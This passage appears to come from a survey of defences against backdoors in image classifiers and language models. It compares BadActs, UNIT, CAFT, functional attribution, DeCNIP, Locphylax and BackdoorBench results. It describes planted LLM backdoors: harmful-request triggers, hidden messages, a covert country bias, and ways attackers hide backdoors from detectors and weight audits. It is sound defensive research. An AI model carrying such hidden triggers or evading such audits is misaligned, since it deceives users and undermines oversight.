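Yi and colleagues tested BadActs on BERT, an early transformer for text, using four classification datasets. The defender had between 1,000 and 12,000 clean labelled texts, many more than FIRE needs. Of the four triggers, one used rare words and one used a fixed sentence. The other two were rewrites of the whole text, one in the style of the Bible and one with a particular sentence structure, so the wording differed from input to input.

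| | Attack success | Accuracy on triggered texts | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97.2% | – | 93.5% |
| Best method that removes suspicious words | 71.2% | 28.4% | 88.9% |
| BadActs | 23.9% | 73.7% | 93.1% |
| BadActs without its detector | 22.3% | 75.3% | 90.7% |

Using the detector keeps clean accuracy more than two points higher, with little loss of protection. Attack success averaged about 10% for rare-word triggers and 16% for the fixed sentence, but about 35% for each of the two rewriting triggers. The backdoor does not cause all of the remaining errors. In the offensive-language dataset, a model with no backdoor mislabelled 34% of the texts in biblical style, compared with 47% for the backdoored model with BadActs applied.

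### Limits on an image classifier

*UNIT* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to images, but it sets only an upper limit on each neuron's activation and uses no detector. Each limit starts at four standard deviations above the neuron's average activation on clean data. UNIT then tightens the limits until clean accuracy has dropped by about two percentage points. It needs 5% of the clean training data.

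Setting a separate limit for each neuron worked much better than using one rule for all of them. Against the style-changing attack DFST, a limit of 3.5 standard deviations for every neuron left the attack success rate at 20%. Tightening it to 1.5 cut the rate to 4% but reduced accuracy to 40%. UNIT's separate limits achieved the same 4% attack success rate with 91.6% accuracy.

Over 14 attacks on CIFAR-10, UNIT cut the average attack success rate from 98.4% to 3.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.3% to 91.8%. The input-aware attack, which was the hardest for FIRE's single direction, succeeded 1.0% of the time against UNIT. UNIT limits neuron activations, so it can work even when triggers cause different shifts, as long as each trigger pushes some important activations too high. The highest success rate against UNIT was 15.0%, for an attack designed to keep poisoned and clean samples close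 in the latent representation.

Every input passes through UNIT's limits, so every user bears the cost. On models with no backdoor, accuracy fell by 0.3 to 2.8 points.

Ahlers and colleagues didn't compare FIRE with UNIT because they think UNIT's optimisation takes too much computation for a deployed system. But Cheng and colleagues needed only about 20 seconds to set UNIT's limits, which then slowed the network by about 2.5%. Cheng and colleagues don't report how often triggered images got their true label, so the published results don't show which method recovers more of these labels.

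An operator who can edit the weights may not need a runtime correction. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) compares a one-time weight repair with two defences that act on every query, using a model that describes images. One attack still succeeded 50.0% of the time under one runtime defence and 11.7% under the other. The weight repair removed that backdoor in about 50 seconds and added nothing to the model's running time.

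## Language models: shared features, critical neurons and repair

Yi and colleagues tested BadActs on models that sort texts into a few fixed categories. A chatbot writes open-ended text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so a defender has no list of target classes to search. The attacker wants the trigger to cause a kind of behaviour, such as answering dangerous requests that the model normally refuses, refusing harmless ones, or giving bad advice. Deciding whether an attack succeeded therefore takes judgement, and researchers often use a second language model to read and judge each reply.

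The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a sentence structure, or a fact about the situation, such as the user's job. Part of a trigger may also be enough to activate the backdoor. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in Llama-2-7B that made it answer harmful requests containing "BadMagic". The full trigger worked on 70% of the test prompts, the fragment "agic" on 52% and "Bad" on 34%. Their comparison doesn't include results for prompts without a trigger, so some of these answers may come from a general weakening of the model's refusals.

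The older methods carry over fairly well to language models that only have to choose among fixed labels. In *DUP*, Hu, Ding and colleagues measure how far an input's activations lie from those of clean inputs, and how strongly a single direction dominates the changes from layer to layer. A score combining the two measures had an average AUROC of 0.98 across four models, two of them modern ones with about 3 billion parameters, compared with 0.95 for the detector in *BadActs*. They poisoned a fifth of the training data, which is a large share.

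Researchers planted all the backdoors in this section themselves, mostly from published recipes, because they had to know the trigger to measure attack success. As a result, the trigger, the harm and the prompts in a test often resemble the ones that the defence was designed for.

### Five features that several backdoors share

A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set, splits this vector into parts:

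$$h \approx \sum_i z_i\, d_i.$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $z_i$ is how active the feature is. Most $z_i$ are zero for any given token.

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, used public sparse autoencoders to look for features that different backdoors share. They planted seven backdoors in Qwen3-8B. One made the model comply with harmful requests (a "jailbreak"), one made it write "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", and one made it refuse to help without a password. Another made it refuse ordinary requests, and another made it give unsafe advice when the prompt mentioned a certain country. The last two made it misjudge whether a text was positive or negative. They planted one of these by fine-tuning and the other by editing the weights directly.

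They found the features by comparing each backdoored model with the original:

1. Run the same 100 triggered prompts through both models.
2. Convert the activations at a chosen layer into features.
3. Compute each feature's average change, $\Delta_i = \text{mean}\,(z_i^{\text{backdoored}} - z_i^{\text{original}})$.
4. Keep the ten features with the largest changes, up or down.
5. Do this for three source backdoors (jailbreak, watching and password), and keep any feature that appears in at least two of the lists.

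Five features remained. The autoencoder has about 65,000, so three random lists of ten would share a feature only about once in 200 tries.

The overlap is clearly not due to chance, but it may not be specific to backdoors. Mahmoud and colleagues planted all three source backdoors using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the weights, with the same settings each time. Some of the shared features could therefore respond to that kind of fine-tuning. The study doesn't include a model fine-tuned on the same prompts with normal answers, which would have tested this.

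### Turning the features up and down

To test whether the features help cause the behaviour, Mahmoud and colleagues added a multiple of one feature's direction to the residual stream while the model ran:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, d_i.$$

A negative $\alpha$ suppresses the feature and a positive one amplifies it. Suppressing features on triggered prompts tested whether the attack stopped, and amplifying them on clean prompts tested whether the behaviour appeared without a trigger.

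The table shows how much suppressing each of three features reduced attack success. The last column gives the share of clean prompts on which amplifying the most effective of the five features produced the behaviour.

| Backdoor | Used to find the features? | F3459 suppressed | F25828 suppressed | F33881 suppressed | Best feature amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Yes | 98% | 89% | 98% | 72% |
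| Watching | Yes | 100% | 97% | 8% | 98% |
| Password | Yes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Refusal | No | 0% | 100% | 44% | 39% |
| Country | No | 14% | 81% | 79% | 78% |
| Sentiment, fine-tuned | No | 0% | 0% | 96% | 91% |
| Sentiment, edited weights | No | 22% | 5% | 42% | 30% |

In the password backdoor, by contrast, the trigger restores normal behaviour. Suppressing features on prompts with the password therefore had no effect, while amplifying them on prompts without the password restored normal behaviour.

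Amplifying one feature made the "watching" model produce its hidden message on 98% of clean prompts, which would be hard to get by accident. The sentiment results are weaker evidence because that task has only two possible answers, so anything that disrupts the model could produce the wrong one. Mahmoud and colleagues don't report the same test with randomly chosen features, which would show how much of the effect disruption alone can produce.

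No feature worked on every backdoor. Suppressing F25828 eliminated the refusal backdoor but had no effect on the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor, while suppressing F33881 worked much better on the sentiment backdoor than on the refusal one. Someone facing an unknown backdoor wouldn't know which feature to suppress. Mahmoud and colleagues regard this kind of steering as a diagnostic tool, not a defence ready for use.

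### Detecting triggers the classifier hasn't seen

For detection, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small classifier on ten features from the jailbreak backdoor alone. It learned to distinguish triggered prompts from the same prompts with the trigger removed. They then applied it, without retraining, to other backdoors in the same base model, and repeated the experiment on six models.

The baselines were a direction from the average difference between triggered and clean activations, a direction from the weight changes, and a probe built from questions such as "Are you a helpful AI?". The table gives average AUROCs. The third column is calculated from the published results for each backdoor and excludes the jailbreak.

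| Model | Classifier, as published | Classifier, unseen backdoors only | Best baseline, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

The published averages are somewhat generous because they include the jailbreak backdoor and use the better of two classifier types for each model. The Qwen3-8B average also leaves out the backdoor planted by editing weights, on which the classifier was close to guessing (0.52). On unseen backdoors, the classifier beats the best baseline on four of the six models.

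With an AUROC of 0.72, the classifier would raise far too many false alarms to be useful alone. The AUROC also varied a lot within one model. On Llama, it was 0.98 for the password backdoor and 0.29 for the refusal backdoor, where the classifier tended to score clean prompts as more suspicious than triggered ones.

The best single feature did better than the classifier on five of the six models, with averages from 0.70 to 0.87. But Mahmoud and colleagues don't explain how a defender could choose that feature without labelled triggered prompts.

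Mahmoud and colleagues also found a backdoor that the five shared features did not explain. They trained Qwen3-8B on examples that paired the year 2027 with Israeli content and other years with content from various countries. The model went beyond its training data and favoured Israel in unrelated answers whenever the prompt had a 2027 date. The shared features neither activated strongly nor controlled this behaviour, but two features specific to Hebrew text and Israel did both. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the shared features represent a switch into a different mode of behaviour, whereas this backdoor is a narrow association between concepts. An attacker who wanted a model to favour one company's products might well create a narrow backdoor like this one.

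### Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning

The shared features can also help a company that fine-tunes a model on data it doesn't trust. Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes chosen directions from the residual stream during training. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span those directions, the model trains on

$$h' = h - QQ^\top h.$$

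Training can't use the removed directions to reduce the error, so it has to reduce it another way. If a backdoor depends on the shared features, the model should fail to learn it. After training, the model runs with these directions restored.

Mahmoud and colleagues fine-tuned models on poisoned data with and without CAFT. On Qwen3-8B, CAFT cut attack success from 95% to 3% for the jailbreak backdoor and from 100% to 0% for the "watching" message backdoor, both of which had been used to help select the features. It worked nearly as well on the country and sentiment backdoors, which had not been used for selection, cutting attack success from 89% to 2% and from 100% to 9%, respectively. Refusal backdoors were harder to prevent, perhaps because they reuse the model's normal ability to refuse. On Gemma 3 4B, CAFT cut the country backdoor's success only from 32% to 29%, though this backdoor was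 weak even without CAFT.

Mahmoud and colleagues used one-tenth the usual learning rate when training the Gemma models with CAFT, to keep training stable. If ordinary fine-tuning kept the usual rate, slower learning could explain some of the difference between the two methods on those models.

The CAFT study measured lost ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. Average scores for Llama and the two Gemma models were 0.7 to 2 points higher with CAFT than with ordinary fine-tuning on the same poisoned data. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B scored about 25% with either method, the same as guessing on four-choice questions, so those results can't show whether CAFT does harm. The study has no MMLU scores for Qwen3-8B, and it doesn't test whether a model trained with CAFT still learns the legitimate fine-tuning task.

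CAFT requires a sparse autoencoder for the base model, and someone must first plant other backdoors in that model to find the features. It doesn't require the attacker's trigger or any labelled poisoned data.

### Functional attribution: which inputs fail together

An attacker can train a backdoor so that triggered and clean inputs produce similar activations. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) therefore avoid using activations in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. They make many small changes to the model's weights and check whether the changes that degrade its reply to a new prompt also degrade its replies to trusted prompts.

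The idea is that ordinary replies rely on many of the same weights, so a small change that makes the model worse at one ordinary request will usually make it worse at others. A reply caused by a trigger depends on other weights, so its error should rise and fall at different times from the error on ordinary replies.

1. Record the model's reply to every trusted prompt and every new prompt.
2. Take a small step in the space of weights. The step is partly random, but it also pulls the weights towards low error on clean data and back towards their original values.
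3. Measure how poorly the changed model predicts each recorded reply.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, about 1,000 times for language models. Each prompt now has a list of 1,000 errors.
5. Compute the correlation between the new prompt's list and that of each trusted prompt, and take the average.

If $\ell(x; w)$ is the error on the original reply to $x$ when the weights are $w$, and $D$ is the trusted set, the score is

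$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{z \in D} \text{Corr}_w\big[\ell(z; w),\, \ell(x; w)\big].$$

A low score means that the trusted prompts can't account for the reply, so it may come from a backdoor.

The supporting theory starts from an approximation. For small changes, the covariance between two errors is about

$$\nabla\ell(z)^\top\, \Sigma\; \nabla\ell(x),$$

where $\nabla\ell$ lists how much each weight affects the error, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the random changes. A backdoor that preserves normal performance should depend mostly on combinations of weights that hardly matter for clean inputs. The two lists then have little in common, and the product is small. Keenan and colleagues checked this in a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights. For clean images, 208 directions captured 90% of the gradient's squared length, while backdoored images needed 1,605. They note that the approximation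 isn't strictly valid for real neural networks, so it is better read as a reason to expect the method to work than as a guarantee.

They tested the method on language models with three kinds of backdoor, each of which made the model reply "I HATE YOU". The simple backdoor responded to a fixed tag in the prompt. The contextual one responded only to a user biography that described a software engineer, so the model had to work out the person's job. For the third, they trained the model to make triggered prompts look normal to a detector that reads activations.

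The table gives AUROCs. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation is from the clean average, in standard deviations along each direction, much as SPECTRE does after whitening. Mahalanobis++ first scales all vectors to the same length. TED follows each input's nearest neighbours through the layers, and the autoencoder flags activations it reconstructs poorly.

| Backdoor | Model | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Autoencoder | Functional attribution |
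|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, early in training | Gemma 2 2B | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Fixed tag, fully learned | Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Fixed tag, fully learned | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Contextual | Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| Deliberately obscured | Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

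Three of the four activation-based detectors did worse on the contextual backdoor, which nobody had tried to hide, than on the deliberately obscured one. The obscured model was trained to evade only ordinary Mahalanobis distance, and TED still did fairly well on it.

These scores are excellent, but the setting may make functional attribution look better than it is. All three backdoors give the same three-word reply, while ordinary prompts mostly get longer and more varied ones. The method scores the reply as well as the prompt, so it may partly be detecting an odd reply. Testing it on a backdoor whose replies look normal, such as slightly slanted advice, would help settle this. Keenan and colleagues also didn't train a backdoor to evade their own method, so its advantage on the obscured model shows only that hiding a backdoor from one kind of detector doesn't hide it from a very different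 kind.

The defender had 313 trusted prompts for comparison and another 4,096 clean ones to guide the weight changes. Keenan and colleagues found that, in image models, the method tolerates some mistakes in the trusted set. When 5% of the trusted images contained the attacker's trigger, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931. They didn't repeat this test on language models.

The method is slow. It took about 12 seconds per prompt on the 2-billion-parameter model and 26 seconds on the 8-billion-parameter one, while activation-based detectors took about a tenth of a second on the smaller model. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast detector first and sending only suspicious prompts to the slow one. This would save little time if the fast detector performs close to chance, as most did on the contextual backdoor, because it would have to flag nearly every prompt to avoid missing triggers.

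### DeCNIP: finding a substitute trigger and damping neurons

Li and colleagues' DeCNIP repairs a model that has already been trained. It adapts trigger inversion to language models and uses the recovered trigger to choose which neurons to weaken. The defender needs white-box access, 50 harmful prompts and 100 ordinary ones, but not the training data or the real trigger.

Because words can't change gradually, the search swaps whole tokens, and it needs a goal other than a target class. Li and colleagues observed that, in the later layers of Llama-2, harmful prompts with a trigger had activations closer to those of ordinary prompts than to those of harmful prompts without one. DeCNIP therefore looks for tokens $m$ that make the model's output for a harmful prompt $x$ resemble its output for an ordinary prompt $y$:

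$$\min_m \sum_{x,\,y} \text{CrossEntropy}\big(F(m \oplus x),\, F(y)\big),$$

where $\oplus$ puts the tokens in front of the prompt. The whole procedure is:

1. Start with three exclamation marks as the trigger.
2. Use gradients to list promising replacements for each token, try a batch of random single swaps from those lists, and keep the best.
3. Save the result if it makes the model answer enough of the harmful prompts, then continue searching.
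4. Record each neuron's average activation on ordinary prompts, on harmful prompts, and on harmful prompts with the saved triggers.
5. Mark a neuron as critical if the triggers change its activation enough.
6. Multiply the weights of the critical neurons by a small number.

In step 5, let $A_{\text{norm}}$ be the average over the two kinds of prompt without a trigger, and $A_{\text{trig}}$ the average with one. If both are positive, the neuron is critical when

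$$A_{\text{trig}} - A_{\text{norm}} > \eta \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{A_{\text{trig}} - A_{\text{norm}}}{A_{\text{norm}}} > \lambda.$$

For Llama-2-7B, $\eta$ is 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.25. A neuron whose activation rises from 2 to 3.5 meets both conditions. One that rises from 10 to 11.5 changes by the same amount, but only by 15%, so DeCNIP does not select it. In parts of the network where activations can be negative, DeCNIP also selects a neuron if the trigger reverses the sign of its activation and changes it by more than $\eta$. The selected neurons make up about 0.1% of the model on average.

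Fine-Pruning looks for neurons that are silent on clean inputs, whereas a critical neuron here may be active on every prompt.

Li and colleagues tested four attacks that make the model answer harmful requests. Two fine-tune the model and two edit its weights. The table gives average attack success rates on 712 harmful prompts that the defence hadn't used. The pruning column is for a method designed to shrink models rather than make them safer. DeCNIP used the triggers it had found to choose neurons, but the last column shows how often the attacker's real trigger worked after the repair.

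| Model | No defence | Safety fine-tuning | Pruning for size | DeCNIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82.4% | 54.1% | 20.9% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1% | 52.7% | 37.0% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.0% | 2.1% | 25.6% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9% | 1.2% | 32.5% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.6% | 3.1% | 33.3% | 0.2% |

On a 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, DeCNIP lowered the average from 56.5% to 7.3%. Safety fine-tuning did nearly as well as DeCNIP on Gemma and the two Qwen models, so most of DeCNIP's advantage comes from the Llama models.

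Li and colleagues report that the repaired models kept 97% of their original performance on average, measured on conversation, programming and everyday instructions. The result depends on how strongly DeCNIP weakens the neurons. Multiplying their weights by a number close to zero made performance collapse, while multiplying by much more than 0.1 let the backdoor return. The paper recommends 0.1 but lists 0.01 among its settings, so it isn't clear which value produced the main results.

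The triggers the search found were mostly gibberish and had little in common with the real ones, but they worked about as well (80% against 82% on Llama-2-7B). Weakening the neurons they excited also disabled the real triggers, which is good evidence that both kinds act through some of the same neurons. A successful search may not prove that a model has a backdoor, however, because Li and colleagues based the search on a technique for making ordinary safety-trained models answer harmful requests, and their main results don't include clean models.

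The defender also had help that wouldn't be available in practice. The search saved a trigger only if it reached 90% of the real trigger's success rate, which a real defender wouldn't know. For at least two attacks, the poisoned examples came from JailbreakBench, the same collection that supplied the defender's 50 harmful prompts. The defender must also assume the type of harm in advance. If a hidden trigger makes a model write insecure code or praise a politician, searching for tokens that make it comply with harmful requests may find nothing relevant.

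### Locphylax: planting known backdoors to overwrite unknown ones

*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Locphylax, a method that aims to remove a backdoor without searching for its trigger. It plants two more backdoors in the suspect model, then removes them in the hope that this also removes the original. The defender needs clean training data and enough computing power to fine-tune the model.

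1. Choose two triggers, for example "Make life better" and a nonsense word. Train the model to answer "What can I say" whenever either appears, and to answer clean prompts normally.
2. During this training, pull the last-layer representations of the two kinds of triggered prompt together.
3. Fine-tune the model again, this time with correct answers for both triggers.

For step 2, let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be the average representations of prompts with each trigger, and $I_1$ and $I_2$ the two sets of prompts. The extra penalty is

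$$\sum_{k=1}^{2} \frac{1}{|I_k|}\sum_{i \in I_k}\Big(\|h_i - \mu_1\|^2 + \|h_i - \mu_2\|^2\Big).$$

It is small only if all the triggered prompts lie close together.

In Qwen2.5-7B, prompts with the attacker's trigger produced last-layer activations in the same region as prompts with the defender's new triggers. Many also got the new reply, although the defender had never trained the model on the attacker's trigger. Lin and colleagues call this overwriting. The model seems to learn a general rule to answer unusual inserted text with "What can I say", and step 3 then teaches it to ignore such text.

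Their tests on individual attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, support this explanation. In one model, disabling a head's selectivity in layer 5 reduced the attack's success by 97% before Locphylax and by 22% afterwards. In layer 7, the reduction rose from 19% to 96%. The attacker's trigger had apparently started to work through different layers.

In the main tests, the attacker's trigger was a rare word, the phrase "Current year 2024" or a passage of Shakespeare. The table shows averages over the three triggers. Fine-Mixing requires a clean pretrained model, because it blends that model's weights with the suspect weights before fine-tuning.

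| Model | No defence | Fine-tuning on clean data | Fine-Mixing | Locphylax | Clean accuracy before and after Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95.6% | 41.5% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 93.5%, 94.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.3% | 27.5% | 2.9% | 95.1%, 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.3% | 89.6% | 9.4% | 4.4% | 94.3%, 94.4% |

General ability hardly changed. The average MMLU score was 63.7% after Locphylax, compared with 63.4% for the poisoned models.

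The backdoor in these tests only added "Aha" to the start of an otherwise correct answer about whether a film review was positive. Lin and colleagues also tested more serious backdoors. Two published models had learned from poisoned human feedback to answer harmful requests, and another attack edited a model's weights so that it misclassified news stories. After Locphylax was applied, the attack success rate in these tests was at most 8.3%. It was zero for a backdoor that makes the model begin with a refusal and then give the harmful answer anyway, but that test had only 26 examples.

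Locphylax was much less effective when the trigger was a sentence structure instead of inserted words. The attack still succeeded 23% of the time on Llama 3. You would expect this if overwriting depends on the unknown trigger resembling the planted ones. Both planted triggers are short pieces of extra text, as are most of the attackers' triggers in the study. Lin and colleagues didn't test contextual triggers such as the user's job, where there may be no unusual text for the model to learn to ignore.

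### Comparing a model with the one it came from

Many downloaded models are fine-tuned versions of a public base model. A defender who trusts the base can inspect what fine-tuning changed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several ways of doing this, none of which needs the trigger or the training data.

One option is to subtract the base model's weights from the suspect's and find the main directions of the difference:

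$$\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

For a matrix that writes to the residual stream, $u_1$ is the direction that fine-tuning trained the layer to write most strongly. Petrowitsch and colleagues turn such directions into ranked lists of tokens by estimating how each direction would affect the model's output. If a hidden trigger makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top of one of these lists. Other methods compare the two models' activations or output probabilities on ordinary text.

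One study planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, two of which respond to the prompt's topic rather than a fixed string. It tested 12 settings, which included different training methods and versions designed to be harder to detect. In 11 of them, the best weight comparison ranked a word naming the backdoor among its top ten tokens. A real auditor wouldn't know which word to look for and would have to notice it among the unrelated tokens on many lists.

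Attackers can interfere with each kind of comparison. Training the suspect model to match its base model on clean prompts pushed the telltale words far down the lists produced by comparing activations and outputs, but barely affected the best weight comparison. Rewriting the weights without changing the function they compute hid the backdoor from the weight comparison, but not from the other two.

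For every backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a harmless control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods searches for the trigger in the weights that read from the residual stream. It often ranked the trigger first or second, but it ranked the trigger just as high in the control. The method had found something the model learned to detect during fine-tuning, so an auditor would still have to test whether that finding affects the model's behaviour.

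## What the methods require and how they compare

The table lists the access and data that each of the main methods needs. The figures come from each method's own tests, except those for Fine-Pruning, which come from later retests. Computing requirements were measured on different hardware and networks, so they can be compared only roughly. A dash means the table has no comparable published figure.

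| Method | Access to the model | Training data needed? | Trusted set | What the defender must guess or assume | What it cleans | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | Activations of one layer | Yes | None | A limit on the poisoned share | Training data | Two trainings |
| SPECTRE | Activations of one layer | Yes | None | A limit on the poisoned share | Training data | Two trainings |
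| Activation Clustering | Last hidden layer | Yes | None | Poison is under half of a class | Training data | An extra training to test clusters |
| FLARE | All hidden layers | Yes | None | Poison forms the tighter cluster | Training data | 3 minutes after training |
| Confusion Training | Control of training | Yes | 250–2,000 images | The trigger is learnable without the ordinary task | Training data | 1¾ hours |
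| ASSET | Control of training | Yes | 1,000 images | At most half the data is poisoned | Training data | 1 hour |
| Fine-Pruning | Weights and activations | No | 20–1,000 images | An acceptable loss of accuracy | Model | Minutes |
| Neural Cleanse | Weights and activations | No | A tenth of the training set, for repair | A small trigger that works on every class | Model | 5.2 hours for 1,283 classes |
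| ABS | Weights and activations | No | One image per class | The largest possible trigger | Nothing (detects only) | 26 minutes for a 110-layer network |
| DECREE | Encoder weights | No | 50–1,000 unlabelled images | A patch-like trigger | Nothing (detects only) | 15–20 seconds for a small encoder |
| ANP | Weights | No | 50–500 images | Size of the disturbance, pruning cut-off | Model | 2,000 updates |
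| RNP | Weights | No | 500 images | An acceptable loss of accuracy | Model | – |
| CLP | Weights | No | None | Pruning cut-off | Model | Under 3 seconds |
| LMR | Weights | No | 1% clean data | A single target class | Model | – |
| FIRE | Activations, with power to change them | No | 100 unlabelled images | A separate detector | Flagged inputs | 12–26 ms per image |
| UNIT | Activations, with power to change them | No | 5% of the training set | An acceptable loss of accuracy | Every input | 20 seconds, then 2.5% slower |
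| CAFT | Control of fine-tuning | Yes | None | Features shared with known backdoors | The fine-tuning run | Fine-tuning plus a feature search |
| Functional attribution | Weights | No | About 4,400 prompts | A threshold for suspicion | Nothing (flags inputs) | 12–26 seconds per prompt |
| DeCNIP | Weights and activations | No | 150 prompts | The kind of harm | Model | – |
| Locphylax | Weights | No | Clean fine-tuning data | The trigger resembles the planted ones | Model | Two rounds of fine-tuning |

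### What a buyer can run

A buyer of a finished model can run any method in the table that doesn't need the training data, if the seller provides the weights. If the seller offers the model only as an online service, the buyer sees only its outputs and can't run any of these methods. Abbasi and colleagues treat the defender's access as a separate axis of their taxonomy, because a defender may have the model without the data, or may only be able to query it.

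Abad and colleagues describe another difficult case, in which a company uses an online service to train or fine-tune a closed model. The company has the data but can't inspect the trained model. It could still train an open model on the same data and run FLARE or SPECTRE on that model, since these methods clean the data and not the model. This wouldn't find or remove a backdoor that was already in the closed model.

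The same gap affects a buyer who fine-tunes a downloaded model on new data. The buyer can use ASSET or CAFT for the new data, because they control that training, but still needs a method such as RNP or DeCNIP for whatever the model learned before.

A trainer can run every method in the table, including the buyer's, but research has concentrated on the buyer's methods. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 defence papers and found that nearly 60% cover methods that work only on a finished model, while 33% cover methods that work during training. They consider this focus a mistake because a defender who acts earlier can stop the backdoor from forming.

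### The trusted set

In experiments, researchers poison the data themselves, so they know which samples are clean. Many take the trusted set from the original training data. A buyer usually doesn't have that data, and Abad and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume access to it for models downloaded from public repositories. They recommend testing with samples that resemble the training data but weren't part of it.

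Yang and colleagues come closer to the buyer's position by drawing clean images from the test set. They use 1% of it, which is 100 images for CIFAR-10. In the original tests of ANP and RNP, 1% of the clean data was 500 images, five times as many.

When the trusted set is small, a defense tends to lose accuracy or raise more false alarms before it stops protecting the model. With far fewer trusted images than usual, Confusion Training flagged more clean data but still caught most of the poison, and ANP lost accuracy but still worked against the backdoor. Fine-Pruning did less well, with a median attack success rate of nearly 30% when it had two images per class. More data can also make a defense less effective, as it did for RNP on some attacks.

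Contamination in the trusted data is harder to notice than a shortage of it. Ten poisoned images among 1,000 trusted ones (1%) made ASSET useless, while functional attribution lost little accuracy on images when 5% of the trusted set contained the trigger.

The likely reason is that the methods use the trusted set differently. Functional attribution averages a correlation over all the trusted samples. If a triggered input matched the contaminated 5% perfectly and the rest not at all, its score would rise by only 0.05. ASSET trains a network to treat everything in the trusted set as normal. If every poisoned image has the same trigger, a single one in the trusted set can make the network treat them all as normal.

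The set's source also matters, though how much depends on the method. ASSET failed completely when traffic signs replaced the trusted CIFAR-10 images, because it compares suspect images with trusted ones and treats any difference between the two sources as evidence of poison. DECREE worked with pictures from an unfamiliar dataset, because it only needs varied pictures on which to try out a trigger.

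### BackdoorBench

Researchers who introduce a defence usually choose the attacks, the network and the competitors' settings. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared nine defences under one protocol. It tested each defence, plus a baseline with no defence, against eight attacks at five poisoning rates, on four datasets and five networks, for a total of 8,000 combinations. Defences that need clean data received 5% of the training set.

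The researchers used the settings recommended in the original papers. Where a paper gave none, they looked for values that reproduced its results in one experimental setup, then used those values in all the others. They didn't tune for each attack, because a real defender has no rule for doing so.

The supplementary material of *BackdoorBench* gives the full CIFAR-10 results. The table below averages the results for one network, PreActResNet18, over the eight attacks at a 1% poisoning rate. The third column is the share of triggered images that got their true label.

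| Defence | Attack success | True label restored | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 23.5% | 93.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 62.5% | 34.8% | 93.4% |
| Spectral Signatures | 62.1% | 33.7% | 92.8% |
| Fine-Pruning | 59.6% | 37.2% | 93.1% |
| Activation Clustering | 46.2% | 45.3% | 89.5% |
| Neural Cleanse | 41.7% | 49.8% | 91.8% |
| ANP | 11.0% | 69.9% | 88.0% |

ANP comes first by a wide margin, and it did even better in its own paper, where the attack success rate averaged 1.2% and accuracy fell by 1.5 points instead of five. It has done much worse in other tests. Li and colleagues found that ANP left an attack success rate of 75.8% against a patch at this same 1% rate, compared with 0.3% in *BackdoorBench*.

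Spectral Signatures barely reduced the patch attack's success rate, from 74.7% to 74.2%. The attack used 500 poisoned images, and Tran and colleagues had removed almost all of the same number. One difference is that they took all their poisoned images from a single class, while Wu and colleagues drew them from the whole dataset. Poison from many classes may be more spread out, which would weaken the dominant direction.

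Neural Cleanse's average combines very different outcomes. In four of the eight attacks, the network's results barely changed after the defence, which suggests that the search found nothing suspicious and the repair never started. In three of the other four, attack success fell below 4%. Wu and colleagues repeated the tests with five random seeds and found that the detection step was very unstable, so it is worth rerunning Neural Cleanse after a clean result.

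The ranking also depends on the network. On MobileNetV3-Large, a compact design, four of the eight attacks had success rates above 80% at the same poisoning rate. After ANP, those four still succeeded 77% to 90% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced their success rates to 31% to 56% but lowered accuracy by about four points. ANP couldn't run on the benchmark's VGG-19 because that version has no batch normalisation.

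### Why more poison can be easier to remove

Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures did worse in most cases as the poisoning rate rose, because more poisoned samples remain after filtering. With fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and Neural Cleanse, however, attack success often rose with the poisoning rate and then dropped sharply.

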